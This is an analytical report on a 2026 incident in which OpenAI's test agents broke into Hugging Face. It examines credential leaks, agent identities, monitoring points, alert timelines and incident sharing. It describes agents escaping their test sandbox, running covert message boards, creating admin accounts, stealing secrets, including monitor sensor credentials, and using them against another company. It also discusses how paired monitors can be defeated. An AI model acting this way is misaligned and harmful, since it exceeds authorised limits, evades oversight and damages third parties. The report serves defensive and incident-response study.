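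These percentages probably overstate how long a typical leak lasts, because the sample excludes tokens that issuers cancelled before GitGuardian could test them. But the percentages do show that a credential still valid at the first check often stays valid for years.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study, measured how long credentials on websites stayed public. In nine snapshots from HTTP Archive, a record of the web, they stayed public for 12 months on average and 60 at most. Only about 10 percent disappeared in the first month. Taking down the page doesn't cancel the credential, so anyone who copied it can still use it.

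Owners often know that their key has leaked. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million warning emails in 2025. But many owners do nothing, because several programs may use the same key and replacing it can break them all. Issuers can revoke a credential when its owner doesn't act. GitGuardian and Google found leaked private keys for website certificates, which prove a site's identity to browsers, and warned 600 organisations, but fewer than 10 percent replied. The remaining certificates were revoked only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them.

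Automatically cancelling a leaked credential can take a customer's service offline without warning. If the credential is on a public page, that is usually still better than leaving it for anyone to use, and an issuer could give a few hours' notice when the permissions are narrow. Scanning can't resolve every case, because about 45 percent of the leaked credentials were generic passwords, keys and similar secrets with no recognisable issuer to notify.

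On 10 July 2026, OpenAI's agents found 14 tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Hugging Face both hosted the dataset and issued the tokens, so it could have cancelled them before the agents found them. Narrower permissions would also have helped. Hugging Face had encouraged users to switch to "fine-grained" tokens after an earlier breach, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, but all 14 tokens could write to the site.

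### Giving agents identities of their own

Agents often work with ordinary keys that their users put in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, and 2,117 of them still worked. When an agent uses its user's key, the service can't tell whether the agent or the user made a request.

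Several proposals would give each agent its own identity. One builds on SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying software. The system running a program confirms the program's identity, and the program receives a short-lived credential when it needs one. GitGuardian recommends this for AI agents as well as conventional software. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper asked for comments and did not set a standard.

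Academic proposals go further in identifying who is responsible for an agent. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues (2024), suggests giving each running instance of an AI system an ID linked to information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues (2025), proposes extending OAuth so that a service can verify the agent, the person who gave it the task, and the limits that person set.

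Giving a declared agent its own identity would let a service see who operates it, notice when it asks for something outside its task, and cancel its access without locking out its owner or other agents. OpenAI's agents shared one credential for Artifactory, so the credential alone could not show whether an agent was installing software or leaving messages. Separate identities would have made that difference easier to see.

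Short token lifetimes also make leaks less serious, since a token that lasts an hour has usually expired by the time someone finds it. They would not have been enough in the Drift case, because the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens and could keep requesting new access tokens.

None of this reveals much about an agent that uses a person's stolen token. The service sees the person's identity, and the agent has no reason to present its own. A missing agent ID isn't suspicious, because human users won't have one. A service could require every automated client to identify itself, but it would still have to work out which apparent human users were programs.

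Tying a token to a particular machine deals with theft more directly. The token then works only with a secret key that stays on that machine, so a copy from a public dataset is useless. Cloudflare recommends binding sessions, a related control, and restricting the addresses that outside applications can connect from. But an agent that has taken over that machine can use the token from there, and the service can then judge the agent only by its requests.

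## Which monitoring point would notice staging first?

OpenAI had the earliest chance to notice that its agents were preparing to break into Hugging Face. The agents got back onto the public internet more than three days before they first obtained Hugging Face's internal data. They first ran code in the application on Modal a little under two days before that leak, and the dataset that caused it reached Hugging Face three minutes before it. The order of who could notice first would be different for an agent running on published weights, because no model provider would receive its requests.

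### The monitoring points compared

The table compares four monitoring points because the organisation under attack can also monitor for intruders. The false alarm ratings are rough judgements based on how often innocent people do the same things, not measured rates.

| Monitoring point | What it sees | How early | False alarms | Can it tell an agent from a person? | Can it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
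| Model provider | Requests, answers, tool use and any written reasoning | Often before the first outside step, but never if the agent runs on published weights elsewhere | Many for ordinary hacking requests, fewer when an agent writes down a plan to break the rules | Usually, from the tool requests, though a person may be directing the agent | Yes, by cutting off the model, but programs the agent has left elsewhere keep running |
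| Cloud host | Orders, administrative actions, traffic and bills | When someone rents or takes over a machine | Many for relays, fewer for sudden large orders | Rarely | On its own machines, but the agent may move |
| Identity provider | Logins, token use and requests for permissions | When someone first uses a credential | Some for unfamiliar locations, very few for decoy credentials | Sometimes, from speed and working hours | It can cancel a credential, but the agent may hold others |
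| Target | Scans, logins and commands on its own systems | Often only at the break-in | Very many for scans, fewer for odd commands on internal servers | Sometimes, from the style of the commands | Only on its own systems |

OpenAI had an unusually good view in July because it supplied the model, set the task and ran the environment the agents started from. A company that only sells access to a model would have seen the requests and the reasoning, but would not have received an alert about a port sweep on its customer's network.

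Telling an agent from a person is hard for everyone except the model provider. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to watch for machine identities, such as service accounts, that behave like a very fast and tireless human. That helps, but speed and tirelessness don't distinguish an agent from an ordinary script.

Agents with a fixed job may be easier to monitor than people. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* describes a search for misuse on Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI agents. Judging each agent against its usual behaviour in an organisation gave substantially fewer false alarms than judging users alone, because agents are more predictable. This method should work well for an agent that only answers billing questions, but less well for a research agent whose task changes every hour.

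Stopping an agent is harder when it spreads its work across several services. In July the agents used more than 100 single-use addresses on a service that records web requests, according to noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Closing one address would have done little to stop them. Such services also have good reputations, so a filter that blocks disreputable sites would have let the traffic through.

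### Counting back from the first leak

The table shows the lead time for each sign, calculated from the timestamps that OpenAI published. Lead times are counted back from 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first exposed internal data to the agents.

| Sign (UTC) | Time before the leak | Who could have seen it | Did anyone notice at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: message board and unauthorised internet access | About six and a half weeks | OpenAI | Yes, a team at OpenAI |
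| 27 June: port sweep | 13 to 14 days | OpenAI | Yes, through a security alert |
| 5 July, 19:50: unusual activity in Artifactory | 5 days 9 hours | OpenAI | Yes, responders opened an incident |
| 8 July, 00:06: internet access after the rebuild | 76 hours 32 minutes | OpenAI | No known alert |
| 8 July, 16:01: new message board | 60 hours 37 minutes | OpenAI | No known alert |
| 9 July, 08:30: code run in the application on Modal | 44 hours 8 minutes | OpenAI, Modal and its customer | No known alert |
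| 9 July, 16:03: Artifactory issues anonymous tokens valid for a year | 36 hours 35 minutes | OpenAI, as the issuer | No known alert |
| 9 July, 18:59: first upload to the Organization 1 account | 33 hours 39 minutes | OpenAI and Organization 1 | No known alert |
| 10 July, 09:41: agents find and share 14 Hugging Face tokens | 18 hours 57 minutes | OpenAI, and Hugging Face once the agents used them | No known alert |
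| 11 July, 04:35: upload of the dataset that caused the leak | 3 minutes | Hugging Face | No known alert |

People knew about the first three signs before the leak. Investigators reconstructed the rest from logs, so the 44 hours at Modal would have been a warning only if someone had looked at the right application and recognised that its latest visitor was dangerous.

A sign can also come too early to be useful. OpenAI's records show an agent writing a file to Artifactory on 20 April, almost 12 weeks before the leak, but one stray file wouldn't have led anyone to expect a break-in.

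Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines differ on Modal. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands there with full control from 04:01 on 9 July, four and a half hours before the first confirmed code execution in OpenAI's timeline. The companies may be counting different events. Using Hugging Face's time would increase the lead from 44 hours to almost 49, which makes little difference to Hugging Face.

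Which timeline is right matters a great deal to Modal's customer. At 03:32 that morning, complete instructions for getting into the application appeared on the agents' message board. If a monitor had spotted the post immediately, there would have been almost five hours to warn the customer on OpenAI's timeline, but 29 minutes on Hugging Face's.

How much warning Hugging Face had also depends on which harm is counted. Three minutes' warning was no use against the first leak, but the agents didn't run a command on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, almost 11 and a half hours later. At 22:43, by noze's account, one stolen credential gave them control of several clusters. Although Hugging Face had the latest warning, someone who acted on the leak by noon on Saturday could still have prevented most of the damage.

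The agents also left signs while exploring. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that they made every destructive request to its cloud services as a dry run, which tests whether a request would work without carrying it out (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The miners who broke into AWS accounts in 2025 tested their permissions in much the same way. An alert for dry runs of destructive requests from an account that has never made one before could help both cloud hosts and their customers.

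### The alert that didn't stop the test

In June, people at OpenAI had already seen the port-sweep alert, the message board and the movement through the network, but they let the test continue, so earlier detection would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice and to act.

OpenAI doesn't explain the responders' reasoning. They probably thought the activity was harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce things like port sweeps. The activity did come from ExploitGym, but that didn't establish that the agents were staying within the test.

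Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), said OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory but didn't add the monitoring needed to catch further exploits. He called this "nothing short of negligence".

Williams had the benefit of hindsight, but OpenAI's account largely supports his factual point. It lists no new monitoring among the fixes for 5 and 6 July. When responders returned to Artifactory on 20 July, two weeks after rebuilding it, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages.

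Stopping a test is expensive, so it makes sense to ask how likely a break-in has to be before stopping is worthwhile. Suppose a one-day pause costs $20,000 and a break-in costs $10 million. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2 percent chance of preventing the break-in:

20,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.002.

But the company running the test may bear only part of the cost. If it counts only its own $1 million in losses, the threshold rises to 2 percent, and it will ignore some alarms that the victim would have wanted it to act on. A fixed rule about when to stop can correct for this if people follow it.

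### New rules for paging and stopping

OpenAI's new limits allow 30 minutes to notify staff of a severe alert and another 30 for staff to clear it or pause the work. If both had been in force on 19 July, staff would have paused the test by about 13:03, an hour after the security alert. They actually started to stop it at 17:37. OpenAI dates the theft of 956 secrets to 14:43, so the limits could have prevented it.

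That assumes OpenAI would treat an alert from its security tool as severe and apply the limits to it. The published rule covers alerts from reasoning monitors, and the notification limit is a goal.

It is less clear whether the limits would have changed the outcome in June. Responders who correctly traced the port sweep to an authorised test might have dismissed the alert as false for that reason. OpenAI is therefore working on a list of behaviours that require escalation whatever their source, including attempts to bypass a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board would have counted as unauthorised coordination. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

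IANS similarly recommends that organisations decide in advance which kinds of scanning, credential use or evasion count as an incident, and that when one occurs they isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. In July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests only two days after opening an incident.

At Hugging Face, by contrast, several security systems produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but nobody connected them in time or raised the severity of the alerts. Hugging Face has since introduced weekend paging for high-severity signals, but this might not have paged anyone in July because the alerts hadn't been rated high enough. The company says it has also improved detection, which is at least as important.

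### How the two companies connected their cases

The match on 20 July was based on evidence found in both investigations: two stolen credentials, the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory, and the Organization 1 account.

Credentials are useful to match because they are usually long random strings that two people won't come up with independently. However, two intruders can copy the same leaked credential from a public page, so a match doesn't prove that there was only one intruder. The hostname and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely.

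The match came nine days after the first leak and four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public. The agents had been storing files in the Organization 1 account since 9 July, so some of the evidence was available much earlier. But OpenAI didn't know it had an incident to investigate until 19 July, and Hugging Face didn't know whom to ask.

### Combining weak signals

A second source of evidence can make a poor alarm useful. Take the earlier example of a traffic detector that raises 50 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. A separate check, perhaps for an unusual login on the same machine, confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones:

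- True alarms left: 50 × 0.90 = 45.
- False alarms left: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

The second check raises the share of alarms that are real from under 5 percent to about 82 percent. At ten minutes per alarm, the analyst's work falls from 175 hours to about nine. In general, a second check multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by the ratio of the share of true alarms it keeps to the share of false alarms it keeps. Here that ratio is 90, so odds of 1 to 20 become 4.5 to 1.

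The improvement has two drawbacks. Five real intrusions no longer raise an alarm, and a rule that requires both signs can't take effect until the later one appears. Waiting for both the first upload to Organization 1 and the discovery of the 14 tokens would have left 19 hours before the leak instead of almost 34. A company could reduce the problem by pausing an agent after one sign, and banning the customer or calling the police only after the second.

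The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, so that a false alarm from the traffic detector doesn't make a false alarm from the login check more likely. In practice the same innocent event often sets off both. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false alarms come from authorised security tests, and the login check flags 90 percent of those because testers also log in from odd places. It still flags only 1 percent of the other 800:

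(200 × 0.90) + (800 × 0.01) = 188 false alarms.

The 45 true alarms are now only about 19 percent of the total. The check still helps, but the analyst has almost 39 hours of work instead of nine. ExploitGym was this kind of event, since a legitimate hacking test can trigger a port-sweep alert, an identity alert and a reasoning monitor at once.

Two monitors can also miss the same attack. If both read the same log, both will be wrong when an agent has falsified it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included keys to Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't describe the agents using the sensor credentials, but anyone who can open a store holding the keys to both a system and its monitor may be able to defeat both.

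OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls, and is adding separate network restrictions around each sandbox and around the wider cluster. Buying products from two companies doesn't guarantee independence. An organisation can test whether two checks are independent by counting how many of one's past false alarms the other also raised. If the login check flags 1 percent of all innocent activity but 20 percent of the traffic detector's false alarms, the two are far from independent.

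*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* looked for unusual behaviour at three levels, on the reasoning that three related deviations rarely happen by chance. It produced one alert for every 60,000 prompts, few enough for people to read, but the number of alerts alone doesn't show how many were real or how much misuse the system missed.

All of these signals can come from inside one company. Hugging Face eventually caught the July break-in by correlating its own alerts, without any warning from OpenAI. The signs from before the agents reached Hugging Face were in other organisations' records.

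### Sharing signals between companies

Companies have an established way to report software flaws. OpenAI told JFrog about the Artifactory vulnerability on 6 July, and a fix from JFrog can protect everyone who uses the software. But a report about a flaw doesn't warn the people an agent may attack next.

Warnings about suspicious activity usually go through abuse and security mailboxes, law enforcement or industry groups. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The FBI could in principle connect reports from several victims, but it declined to comment to Forlini. According to the published accounts, the two companies made the link.

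Many industries have information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange details of attacks. Large AI developers have the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That could help one developer warn another, but it does less for a small storage service or a Modal customer who belongs to no such group.

The law affects what companies can share. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical details of threats, and requires them to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Congress let the act lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it temporarily, so companies planning a permanent exchange can't rely on its protection lasting. The act also applies more easily to network addresses and malware than to a customer's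 conversation with an AI model. Other US laws limit when service providers can disclose the contents of people's messages, and in the European Union even a network address can count as personal data.

Companies could often avoid sharing conversations. The July match needed only two credentials, a hostname and an account name. The companies could have kept even the credentials secret by converting them into hashes, fixed-length fingerprints that are impractical to reverse, and comparing those instead, since identical credentials produce identical hashes. Hashing wouldn't hide IPv4 internet addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can quickly hash every one and look for matches.

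Companies also have to worry about liability. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported. California has since sued. Lawyers may advise a company to say little until it understands what happened, and by then a warning may be too late. A law that protected prompt warnings but not the conduct behind them would reduce this problem.

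Mandatory reporting also has gaps. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the work in July, which OpenAI never intended to release. Rules tied to a model's release would miss the kind of testing in which most of the serious incidents began. A duty to report unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would cover both released and unreleased models.

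Jessica Hebenstreit, another specialist quoted by IANS, thought OpenAI should have set up and paid for a public working group on practices and controls. The group could agree on common formats for warnings and keep a list of weekend contacts. It would be most useful if it included hosts and credential issuers, because a group of only AI developers wouldn't have had Modal's or Organization 1's records.

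### Independent investigations

METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents defy their developers' or users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The aviation industry has collected reports of accidents and near misses this way for decades.

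METR proposes investigations to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the deepest investigations, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, following a narrower one to establish basic facts.

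This would be too slow to warn the next victim during an attack, but it could show which early signs justify paging someone at night. METR would be an obvious candidate to do the work, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the case for access is still strong. According to a statement reprinted by beSpacific (2026), Wijk and colleagues' work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but has not published a separate CrowdStrike report alongside its own.

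Most of what the public knows about the decision to let the June test continue therefore comes from OpenAI. To understand the decision, investigators would need the original alert, the responders' messages and interviews with the people on call. METR's proposal includes interviews with staff, but most of its questions are about the models. Investigators would also have to ask what the responders knew on 27 June, who had the authority to stop the test, and what they thought would happen if they did.
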